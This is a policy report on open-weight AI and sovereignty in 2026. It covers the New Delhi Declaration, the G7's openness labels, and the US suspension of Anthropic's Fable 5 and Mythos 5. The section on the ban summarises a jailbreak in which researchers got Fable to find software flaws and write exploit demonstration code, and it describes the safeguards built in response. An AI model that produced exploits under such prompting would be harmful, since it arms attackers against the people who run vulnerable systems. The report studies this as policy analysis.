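Of the 40 national language-model projects that had disclosed their methods by January 2026, 17 trained entirely from scratch. The other 23 used existing open weights, some from more than one model, for a total of 36 known uses. Consensus Drift counted 14 uses of Meta's Llama, seven of Mistral's models, six of Google's Gemma and five of Alibaba's Qwen. Nearly two thirds of the 36 uses were of models from American companies.

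More national projects built on Chinese weights in 2025. Only one had used Qwen before then, but four more adopted it that year, one in each quarter. Two were in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati model, K2-Think, came out a few months after the country announced a large data-centre project with American partners. No new project in the index chose Mistral as its base after Poland's PLLuM in February 2025.

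These countries own their copies, but they rely on someone else to publish the next version. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said in 2026 that its new Muse Spark model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Before Meta added safeguards, the model had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers. Meta's safety commitments called for withholding the weights, but this meant that projects built on Llama in Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile might have to find their next base model elsewhere. Alibaba was also signalling a more closed approach, and Beijing could restrict releases.

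The same countries also supply open models. Of 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China, 43 had published weights in some form or promised to. If Meta and Alibaba publish less, more governments may train their own models from scratch and release them. One company's safety decision could then lead to several new open models from developers with less money for testing. These models would probably be less capable than the one Meta withheld, which limits the danger for now.

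### Do open weights make a country independent?

The case for open models as a route to independence is strongest when a country wants to adapt AI and does not need to own the best model. Ukraine chose Google's Gemma as the base for its national language model. Oleksandr Bornyakov, its acting digital minister, wrote in the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". The institute advised most governments against training national models from scratch, because such models soon fall behind. It recommended spending on data, tools and skilled people, which remain useful when a better model comes along.

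Critics reply that a country can swap one dependency for another. The Centre for Future Generations made this point about Europe, where the most capable open weights are Chinese, the leading American models are closed, and Mistral is 6 to 12 months behind on standard benchmarks. According to the Tony Blair Institute, such dependence can grow when a government adopts an open model together with the cloud service and chips that run it best. Huawei, for example, sells DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa. Dependence can also grow when local companies build so many products around one family of models that switching becomes expensive.

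The criticism is right about the long run, but it equates two different risks. An American company or its government can cut off a closed model overnight, stopping every service built on it. If a Chinese company stops publishing models, a hospital that runs an older Qwen model on its own computers can keep using it while looking for a replacement. The hospital loses improvements, including security fixes, and that loss grows as other models get better. A country can reduce the risk by testing several base models and keeping the data and staff it would need to adapt another one.

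Training a model from scratch does not remove the need for foreign suppliers. South Korea plans to spend 83% of its public money for the frontier project on chips from Nvidia, an American company whose exports Washington can restrict. New export limits would not stop South Korea from running a finished model on chips it had already bought, but they could keep it from buying more.

Debates about sovereignty also help explain why safety conditions are so rare. Participants in the Stanford and Carnegie workshop of June 2026 said that middle powers worry mostly about dependence and economic loss. Stanford FSI reported that these countries tend to see cyberattacks, biological threats and uncontrolled AI agents as remote or less urgent. A ministry that regards foreign control as the main danger will naturally write rules about licences and the origin of weights. The participants thought that a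 serious cross-border incident, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, could change those priorities.

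## February to May 2026: the New Delhi Declaration and the G7's shared vocabulary

While they were funding national models, governments also negotiated two sets of joint texts that explicitly addressed openness. In February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that mentioned open source in a single, heavily qualified clause. In May, the G7's digital ministers went into much more detail and agreed on four labels for downloadable AI. The labels show which parts of a model the developer has published and on what terms, but not how capable or dangerous the model is.

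### One clause on open source

The New Delhi summit was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Its declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) mentions open source once, in the part on economic growth. The participants agreed that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" can make AI systems easier to scale up, copy and adapt across sectors.

An application is the program people use, such as one that advises farmers on crop disease. Its code can be open source while the model that answers the farmers' questions is closed and runs on an American company's servers. A government could therefore promote everything the clause describes without supporting the publication of any model's weights. "Other accessible AI approaches" is vaguer and could include discounted access to a closed model. The participants gave no criteria for "where appropriate",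 so each government can apply its own.

They had settled on this wording before they met. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) is a revised draft that the Council's secretariat sent to member states' telecommunications experts on 10 February. Its clauses on open source and security match those in the final declaration word for word.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) took a more favourable view. It read the declaration as recognising open-source AI as a driver of scale and adaptability, with openness appropriate where the context warrants it, and considered this a step beyond the Paris statement. Carnegie linked the wording to India's own position, reporting that policymakers in closed discussions had treated DeepSeek's release as a blueprint for distillation and as evidence that a country could build its own AI with limited resources.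 The declaration does go beyond Paris in that the United States and the United Kingdom signed it. But it is weaker on open models, because the Paris statement referred to open AI models and not just to applications.

### Security through voluntary measures

The participants also recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". The last phrase leaves room for legislation, so the EU could sign without contradicting its AI Act. But no participant promised to test a model, report an incident or hold back a release. The declaration contains nothing on biological weapons or loss of human control, both of which had worried the governments at Bletchley.

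The initiatives attached to the declaration are voluntary too. One of them, the Trusted AI Commons, is a shared collection of security tools, benchmarks and good practices. It could help a small team that is about to publish model weights and may not have the money to design its own tests.

At the summit, AI companies also promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). A closed developer can compile usage statistics from its own records, but an open-weight developer can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so it could report only on the service it runs itself. Improving the testing is equally easy for both, and it has some value for safety because a model that refuses a harmful request in English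 may answer it in a language its developer hardly tested.

Neither promise concerns the thresholds for severe risk that companies accepted in Seoul. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued for binding rules, called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, said that delegates had discussed risks "with greater urgency than ever" in the corridors but left them out of the official outcome. Critics quoted in the Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) thought the text was too generic to protect the public.

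Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes a shift in the summits' focus from safety at Bletchley and Seoul, to "action" in Paris, to spreading AI as widely as possible in New Delhi, though it notes that safety was still part of the discussions. That seems right about the summits, but it does not describe what the governments were doing at home. The EU's duties for systemic-risk models were already in force, and South Korea's AI law had taken effect a month before the New Delhi summit.

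### What so broad an endorsement implies

China, Russia and Iran endorsed the declaration, as did the United States, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and Israel. The number of endorsers rose from 88 on 21 February to 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

The governments that endorsed the declaration trust each other so little that they could only agree on wording that commits them to very little. One can subsidise open models, another can ban them and a third can block exports of closed ones without any of them breaching the declaration. A promise to share findings about dangerous models, or to keep certain capabilities away from hostile states, would need a smaller group of governments.

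Including everyone still has some merit, because Chinese companies publish most of the capable open-weight models, and a safety agreement without China would leave out the developers it most needs to cover. China's presence also doesn't fully explain the weak text, since China had endorsed much stronger language at Bletchley.

A change in American policy is a more likely cause. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his New Delhi speech. He offered other countries "sovereign AI capability", meaning their own systems built on American technology. A clause about open-source applications suits that offer well, whether or not the drafters had it in mind. The New Delhi text also omits the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which had reportedly bothered the Americans in Paris. But India had its own reasons for wanting a summit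 about development. Computer Weekly described the summit's slogan, "Welfare for all, happiness for all", as a deliberate turn away from existential and safety risks.

Britain's signature is harder to explain. A year earlier, the government had refused to sign the Paris statement partly because the text did too little to address "harder questions" about national security. Yet it signed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention national security.

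Others at the summit wanted openness to extend beyond applications. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, argued that every government and hospital running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". An open-source application built on a closed model doesn't provide that, because the supplier can still switch off the model.

### The G7's four labels

On 29 May, the G7's digital and technology ministers met in Paris and approved a *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language*. They accepted that the meaning of open-source AI was contested, and said that the confusion cast doubt on how open such technologies really were. The document is a non-binding reference.

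They began from the idea that openness is a spectrum. Where a model falls on it depends on five things:

- the weights
- the deployment code, which is needed to run the model
- the training code, which includes the programs that clean and filter the data
- the training data
- any restrictions on use in the licence

The ministers created four labels from these. To earn any of them, a developer must release the weights and the deployment code free of charge.

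| G7 label | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Published | All published | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Published | Published, except where sharing is legally or technically impossible; the developer must then describe the missing data in detail | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Not required | Not required | Restricted, for example by commercial use, country or purpose |

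The ministers define an open-source licence as one that lets people use, inspect, modify and redistribute the material without restrictions. They asked anyone who calls an AI "open" to say at least which components are available and whether restrictions apply. The request is aimed at "open washing", or claiming more openness than a developer offers. Meta faced that accusation over Llama 2, which OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) calls "never open source but open innovation". OpenUK, a British industry body, had been Meta's partner at the launch.

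OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is Open Weights AI in the G7's terms, because OpenAI released the weights but not the training data or the full training code. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists the weights of OpenAI's open models as licensed under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use and modification.

Ai2, an American non-profit, releases its OLMo language models with their weights, code and training data. As long as each part carries an open licence, OLMo belongs in the top category, Open Source AI with Open Data. Anyone with enough computing power could retrain the models from scratch, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with gpt-oss-120b.

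Few models qualify for the open-source labels. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the software analyst firm RedMonk, applied the labels to a sample of 68 prominent models. It classed 28 as closed, 20 as Weights Available AI and 20 as Open Weights AI, and none reached either open-source category. DeepSeek came closer than most by publishing some, but not all, of its training code. RedMonk left OLMo out of the sample because it isn't competitive with the leading models.

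### What the labels measure

The labels classify models by components and licence, not capability. A small translation model that runs on a phone and a model that can hack into a bank may both be labelled Open Weights AI. OLMo has a more open label than gpt-oss-120b, but that doesn't indicate which model would be more useful to a criminal.

A developer can also change a model's label without changing the model. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, its licence allowed commercial use but banned certain purposes, such as military use and harming minors, which makes the model Weights Available AI in the G7's terms. If DeepSeek re-released the same weights under the MIT License, which it chose for R1, they would become Open Weights AI.

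Licences written with safety in mind fare worst. Suppose two companies publish equally capable models, and one forbids users to develop weapons. Its model drops to Weights Available AI because the licence restricts use by purpose, while the model whose licence forbids nothing gets the more open label. The practical loss for safety is small, because a licence term won't stop a determined criminal. But ministers who praise openness and rank models by it give developers a mild reason to leave such terms out.

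Most dangers of publication are the same under all four labels, because the developer gives up control of the weights in every case. The labels matter for scrutiny, since outsiders can search the training data only if the developer publishes it. The typology therefore distinguishes the benefits of openness much better than its risks.

The ministers' vocabulary also has no terms for the options between publishing a model and keeping it closed, such as access for vetted researchers or a staged release. These are the options a government would most want to discuss if a model tested badly.

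### Three definitions of the same release

The labels match neither the definitions in EU law nor the Open Source Initiative's standard, which makes them less useful. The differences matter most in Europe, where developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold don't have to document their tests for the authorities.

| What the developer releases | G7 label | Open Source Initiative | EU exemption below the systemic-risk threshold |
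|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, all code and all data under open licences | Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Exempt |
| Weights and all code under open licences; data withheld by choice but described in detail | Open Weights AI | Can be open source | Exempt |
| Weights and deployment code under an open licence, with the architecture and use described | Open Weights AI | Not open source | Exempt |
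| Weights and code under a licence that bans seriously dangerous uses | Weights Available AI | Not open source | Can be exempt, if the ban is proportionate |
| Weights under a licence that limits the number of users | Weights Available AI | Not open source | Not exempt |

The ministers are stricter than the Initiative about data. A developer who could lawfully share its training data but prefers to keep it secret can't use the G7's Open Source AI label, however well it describes the data. The European Commission is more lenient than both, because it exempts models whose developers publish only a summary of the data. As a result, most models that count as free and open source under EU law are only Open Weights AI to the G7, whose members include the EU.

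None of this is a legal contradiction, since the ministers stated that their document does not change national rules. But a company relying on the G7's labels could misread the European exemption, which some Weights Available AI can qualify for and which does not require publishing training code.

### Where the ministers put the risks

The Vision's two passages on risk are not entirely consistent. Near the beginning, the ministers acknowledged that openness should be assessed in light of dual-use concerns (the same ability can serve good and harmful ends), security flaws and supply-chain risks. After describing the benefits, they wrote that future work would be needed on the risks of AI that is "not fully open", such as malicious use, security vulnerabilities and accountability problems.

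Read literally, the second passage links these dangers to closed and partly open models but not to fully open ones. That makes some sense for accountability, because outsiders can examine a fully open model more thoroughly. It makes much less sense for malicious use, because OLMo's weights are as downloadable as those of gpt-oss-120b, and also having the training data doesn't make a model harder to misuse. The ministers may only have meant that partly open models need more study. Either way, they didn't set a deadline for the work or assign it to anyone.

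On the same day, the G7 ministers issued a broader declaration on digital policy with four priorities. It covers openness under the second, boosting AI adoption for economic growth, and misuse under the first, "Promoting Secure AI". There, the ministers recognised that criminals or hostile states might use AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They proposed to address this by building governments' understanding of advanced AI and making risk assessment methods easier to compare, with help from the OECD and the network of national testing institutes. They also praised the Hiroshima process's revised reporting framework.

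The part on secure AI does not address published weights. The closest it comes to openness is a French tool for spotting AI-generated content, which combines several detectors and is open source. In the part on adoption, the ministers did ask for greater clarity in managing possible risks, but their reason was that ambiguity might undermine trust and slow adoption.

This separation lets ministers support open models for small businesses and oppose AI-assisted attacks without weighing one against the other. Most people would agree with each position. The two conflict when the same model is useful to both small businesses and attackers, and the declaration contains no procedure for that case.

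The UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), a page introducing the text to British readers, lists its first subject as "AI safety", but the ministers did not use the word "safety" anywhere in that part. They probably chose "secure" for the heading deliberately, since Britain and the United States had both already removed "safety" from the names of their testing institutes.

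### The Open Source Initiative's part in the drafting

The Open Source Initiative helped the G7 with its definitions. According to the Initiative (2026), its staff worked with the governments for three months, helped draft the Vision and took part in negotiations online and in Paris. Its executive director, Duane O'Brien, presented the result to the ministers and called it the first document of its kind written with so much direct involvement from the open-source community. The ministers thanked the Initiative in their declaration.

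The Initiative had useful experience from years of collecting objections to its own definition. It also had an interest in the outcome, because its authority depends on people accepting its account of what open source means. The result was mixed. The G7's Open Source AI label broadly follows the Initiative's definition, and the ministers recognised the community's central role in setting standards. But they also called the meaning of the term contested, which RedMonk took as an implicit rejection of existing definitions. OpenUK wrote more bluntly that the Initiative's definition "did not gain support".

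An open-source organisation was a natural choice for writing definitions of openness, but its role did not include advising on biological weapons. The ministers named no comparable partner for the risks of open models.

### What the OECD found about the benefits

France, which held the G7 presidency, also asked the OECD for a discussion paper. The paper, *Benefits of AI openness*, covers the effects on companies, economic growth and national AI industries but leaves out the risks, as Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* pointed out. An earlier primer, published in 2025 by the OECD and its Global Partnership on AI, examined both benefits and risks, according to *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*.

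The OECD found that open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed models at launch, often at a much lower price. A user doesn't always save money by choosing one, though. UkrINTEI's *ОЕСР*, a Ukrainian summary of the paper, explains that closed cloud services are cheaper for small workloads because they need little setting up, while running an open model oneself becomes cheaper as use grows. The point at which the costs are equal is roughly:

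monthly volume = monthly cost of hardware and staff ÷ price per unit of the closed service

Suppose a closed service charges $5 per million tokens and a ministry could run an open model for $10,000 a month. The two options would cost the same at 2 billion tokens a month. A ministry that needs 200 million would pay $1,000 for the closed service, or ten times as much for the independence of running an open model. One that needs 4 billion would halve its bill by running the open model, provided the same hardware could handle the load.

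The OECD's finding about growth needs more caution. Across 33 countries, the OECD found a positive and statistically significant relationship between economic growth and open-source AI activity, measured by contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But growth could be causing the activity, since a growing economy can employ more programmers. GitHub also mostly records software work, and a country can do a lot of that without publishing the weights of any frontier model. The finding is decent support for open-source AI in general but is little help in deciding whether to publish a particular model.

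The 90% figure also matters for safety, because if open models are that close to closed ones when they are released, much of what closed models can do is soon available without a developer's safeguards. But the figure is an average over many tests, so it can't show whether the missing tenth includes anything dangerous. An open model might match the best closed one in programming and fall far behind it in biology.

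### Does policy need a shared vocabulary first?

O'Brien argues for starting with vocabulary because open-source software succeeded through collaborators' shared understanding of the term. The case is strongest where a government wants to reward openness. A ministry that funds open models, prefers them in its purchasing or exempts them from an obligation has to know which models count as open. Without agreed labels, a company can qualify for these benefits by publishing its weights under a licence that bars competitors from using them.

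RedMonk expects the labels to have another benefit, because companies that publish only weights would have a respectable term of their own and no longer need to use "open source AI". People who insist on complete training data and people who think this impractical have argued for years over who may use that term. RedMonk doubts that the G7 can make anyone adopt the labels and asks whether governments should define an industry's terms at all. It also notes that a definition matters little if no competitive model meets it, although it doesn't think a strict one is a mistake.

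The objection is that words were never the main disagreement between governments. In 2024 American officials and their critics knew what published weights were, and argued over whether the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. The EU put its own definition into binding law two years before the G7 had labels. Ministers can appear to make progress on open models by describing how open a model is, without addressing whether it should be published.

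The objection is largely right about risk, but the labels still have a use. Safety policy needs careful definitions of capability more than of openness. Tse and colleagues, whose framework for frontier open-weight models appeared in November 2026, count any release with published weights as open, whatever else the developer shares. But they define capability narrowly, and would concentrate on the few open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in areas where a model could do serious harm, to avoid burdening everyone else. A government following that approach would first ask whether a model can, say, guide a novice through making a pathogen. The G7's labels would help later, in working out how much outsiders can check for themselves.

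The G7 moved somewhat closer to this in the autumn. On 20 October its ministers met online to discuss the security of frontier models, and the chair's statement named loss of control as well as misuse (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). The ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before a model goes on the market, when the developer of an open model still has full control of it. They also saw a need to coordinate how they share information about risks and incidents.

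The statement did not commit anyone to these measures. Four groups shared the G7's work on the subject, dealing with digital policy, cybersecurity, financial supervision and foreign affairs. The ministers considered a high-level group to connect them if a serious development involved all four, but left it as an option.

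## June 2026: American limits on closed models and allies' demand for access

On 12 June 2026, two weeks after the G7's ministers praised openness in Paris, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two strongest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Three days later the G7's leaders met in Evian, France, where several asked Washington to treat their countries as trusted partners and restore their access. The ban lasted 18 days. By then allied governments had learned that they could lose access to a closed model overnight because of another government's safety concerns.

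### A voluntary review

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerning models that are unusually good at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Trump gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners". The government would help choose these partners, who would get early access partly to protect critical infrastructure.

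Developers can decline to take part. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or releasing a model. Lawfare reported that the White House cancelled an earlier signing ceremony hours before it was due, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. One concern among critics was that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice. The earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. PPC Land (2026) observed that even the shorter version closely resembled the mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump had revoked on his first day back in office.

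The order does not mention open-weight models or allied governments. An open-weight developer could use the review before publishing, or publish without it.

### The ban and its stated reason

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public, and its filters were strict enough to block many harmless requests about computer security. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

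The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic on the afternoon of Friday 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law can apply inside the country because it treats giving a foreigner there access to controlled technology as a "deemed export". The order restricted who could use the model, wherever its weights were, whereas the export rule of January 2025 would have limited where companies could send a model's weights. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described the order as probably the first export control on specific AI models, after years of controls on chips.

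The department cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's main objection was in effect about marginal risk. It tested other models on the same flaws and found that several less capable ones could also identify them. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's older Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If these results are right, the ban did not keep this ability from anyone. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard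 to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It did support letting the government block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its product back, and its tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. The government could reasonably have worried about more than those flaws. Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, so a jailbreak that defeated all of Fable's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos. Nobody had found such a jailbreak, but Anthropic thought someone probably would. It was relying on monitoring, including keeping customers' data for 30 days, to catch attackers who got through.

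### How access came back

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos to American organisations that the company described as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", Fortune (2026) reported. Four days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

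Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. By Anthropic's account, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That makes the original ban harder to justify, unless officials had evidence they did not share.

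The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to supply computing power for official tests. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One of the four proposed criteria is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow. A common scale would at least let a government and a developer measure a reported jailbreak in the same way before deciding whether to withdraw a model.

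On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 at first to a few partners, the first such request to an American developer before a launch. OpenAI complied, releasing the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) described the companies as approved by the government, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government they were participating. DW reported that OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

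| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners | Unreleased |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | A set of US organisations | About 20 companies |
| From 1 July | General public, worldwide | US organisations first; wider access under discussion with the government | About 20 companies until the limits ended, around 8 July |

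Foreign defenders who relied on Mythos faced a longer wait to regain access than foreign members of the public using Fable. Before the ban, Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, which used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. These organisations included health, power and water providers, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing with the US government when its international partners could regain access.

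When the limits on GPT-5.6 ended, a White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing the June order. But the order only rules out reading its own framework as a licensing requirement. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department had just used one of them. Companies will probably agree to voluntary requests after seeing a competitor lose its two best products in one evening.

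### What the leaders said at Evian

The G7 summit took place from 15 to 17 June, during the ban. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere joined the leaders for a working lunch.

President Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised how dangerous frontier models could be, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they turned off access like a light switch (Associated Press report in Newsday, 2026). France would also spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. At the closing news conference, Macron (2026) agreed that governments had to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and others who threatened their security, but said that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies".

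Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, made a gentler case based on mutual dependence. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she said, according to The National. She argued that Europeans' safe use of the best models was in both sides' interest, since America built those models and Europe was becoming a leading market for AI in industry. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reported that she also praised American efforts to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly. It would have been hard for her to object to the principle, because the Commission was about to gain its own power under the AI Act to order models off the European market.

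Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. Britain had a particular grievance because its AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. An American official said exempting another country would be "completely illogical" and added, "It's America making sure the technology is protected," according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), which relayed a New York Post report.

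### How the trusted partners scheme was meant to work

Delegates discussed a possible exemption from the ban with other American officials, mainly Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, reported for Reuters that the exemption would let a limited number of partners use the American models and build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. The partners might be countries or companies, and nobody published any terms.

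If Washington selected partners by country and recognised Germany, any German bank might qualify. If it chose companies one by one, it could admit one bank and refuse its competitor, and the German government would have little say. Company-by-company selection would have fitted the June executive order better, since officials were already going to help developers choose partners for early access.

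Neither version would have guaranteed access for long. The Commerce Department can withdraw an exemption it has granted, so allies would have needed agreed grounds for suspension, some notice and a way to appeal. In return, the United States could have asked partners to vet their staff, keep records of use and report attempted misuse.

### Protecting the technology or sharing the defence

The American security argument starts from the models' ability to find unknown flaws in software, which can help a bank repair them or help a foreign intelligence service get in. Officials worried particularly about Russia and China, according to DW. Each additional country with access gives a hostile service more places to set up a front company, recruit an employee or steal a login. If the United States exempted its allies, it would also depend on how well they vetted their own users. Because safeguards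 were the only difference between Fable and Mythos, officials had reason to act on a reported weakness before they knew how serious it was.

This argument's weak part is its use of nationality to decide who is dangerous. The ban applied to a foreign engineer defending an American hospital, but would not have applied to an American criminal if Anthropic had been able to tell Americans from foreigners. Officials probably chose nationality because export law, which deals with foreigners, gave officials a power they could use immediately. Checking each customer's identity and purpose would be slower, but more useful against spies and criminals.

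The allies argue that defenders in different countries protect each other. An attack that stops payments at a large European bank also harms the American banks that trade with it. The Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on 1 June, but by mid-June no European bank had received Mythos and the EU was still seeking access to study it.

For widely used software, exclusion may harm the allies less than they suggest. If an American bank finds a flaw in a common database program and reports it, the maker can repair it for everyone. The allies' case for access is stronger for systems that only one organisation uses. American companies won't search the private code of a Polish electricity company, so its own engineers need the tool. Dependence is also less equal than von der Leyen implied, because the United States could withhold the models at once, while Europe had no comparably quick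 way to respond.

These arguments are easier to reconcile for Mythos than their supporters made them sound. The US government let vetted American defenders use Mythos again while it still barred the public from Fable. It could have given vetted hospitals, banks and utilities in allied countries the same access without opening Mythos to everyone there. Fable was different because an inadequate safeguard is inadequate whether the user is American or British. The sensible response was to fix it for everyone, which is how the dispute ended.

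### What the leaders signed

The leaders' main text on frontier AI is a paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), issued on 17 June with the support of Egypt, Kenya and South Korea. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to further discuss AI's opportunities and risks, including those for the financial system, productivity and jobs. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing and identify good practice, and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more.

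The statement contains nothing about open models, the American ban or trusted partners. The leaders called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions" in a passage about energy and other commodities. They also promised to reduce excessive dependence in critical technologies, which is close to what allies wanted from Washington, and to address technology leakage, which is close to what Washington wanted from them. Both promises appear in a paragraph on unfair trade practices.

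Macron listed nine leaders' texts from the summit. The others cover geopolitics, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical materials, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and children's safety online, and none is mainly about frontier AI. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes a further promise of "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models and algorithmic systems. These would be useful for both open and closed models, but the mention of algorithmic systems suggests that the promise comes from the text on children's safety and was not meant for models that can hack into banks.

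Asking finance officials made sense because banks were among the most likely targets. But neither they nor the cyber expert group can decide who may use an American model. The leaders gave written tasks to groups that could study the problem, and left the question of access to private talks with the US government, which had caused the problem.

### What became of the scheme

Macron said that several democracies would build a platform for common standards and shared security findings, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it. Bitter reported that Macron also expected progress on access within weeks, and cited reports of an American-led coalition with a "trusted partner" programme. After the controls ended on 30 June, there was no ban left for the programme to grant exemptions from.

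By early December, there was no public sign that the G7 had adopted it. The digital ministers' October meeting had two subjects, AI security and the protection of young people online, as 春夏冬 reported. The US administration reportedly finalised its framework for frontier models in early August without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Allied governments therefore had no public rules on how to qualify for early access or what would happen if Washington blocked another model.

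Cooperation on other parts of AI continued. In the last week of June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that works to secure supplies of critical minerals and other materials for AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases.

### Why the ban made open weights more attractive

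If Fable had been an open-weight model, the ban could not have affected the copies people already had. An American official worried about a jailbreak would see that as a good reason to keep the model closed, but it also gave a foreign hospital that had built a service on Fable a reason to prefer open weights.

*US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge*, an AFP report in Asharq Al-Awsat, found that companies were growing more interested in open models after the restrictions. Around the same time, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that came close to the best American ones on several benchmarks. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The restrictions can't explain most of that fall, because they came only in mid-June and customers were already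 looking for cheaper models. OpenRouter users can also switch models unusually easily.

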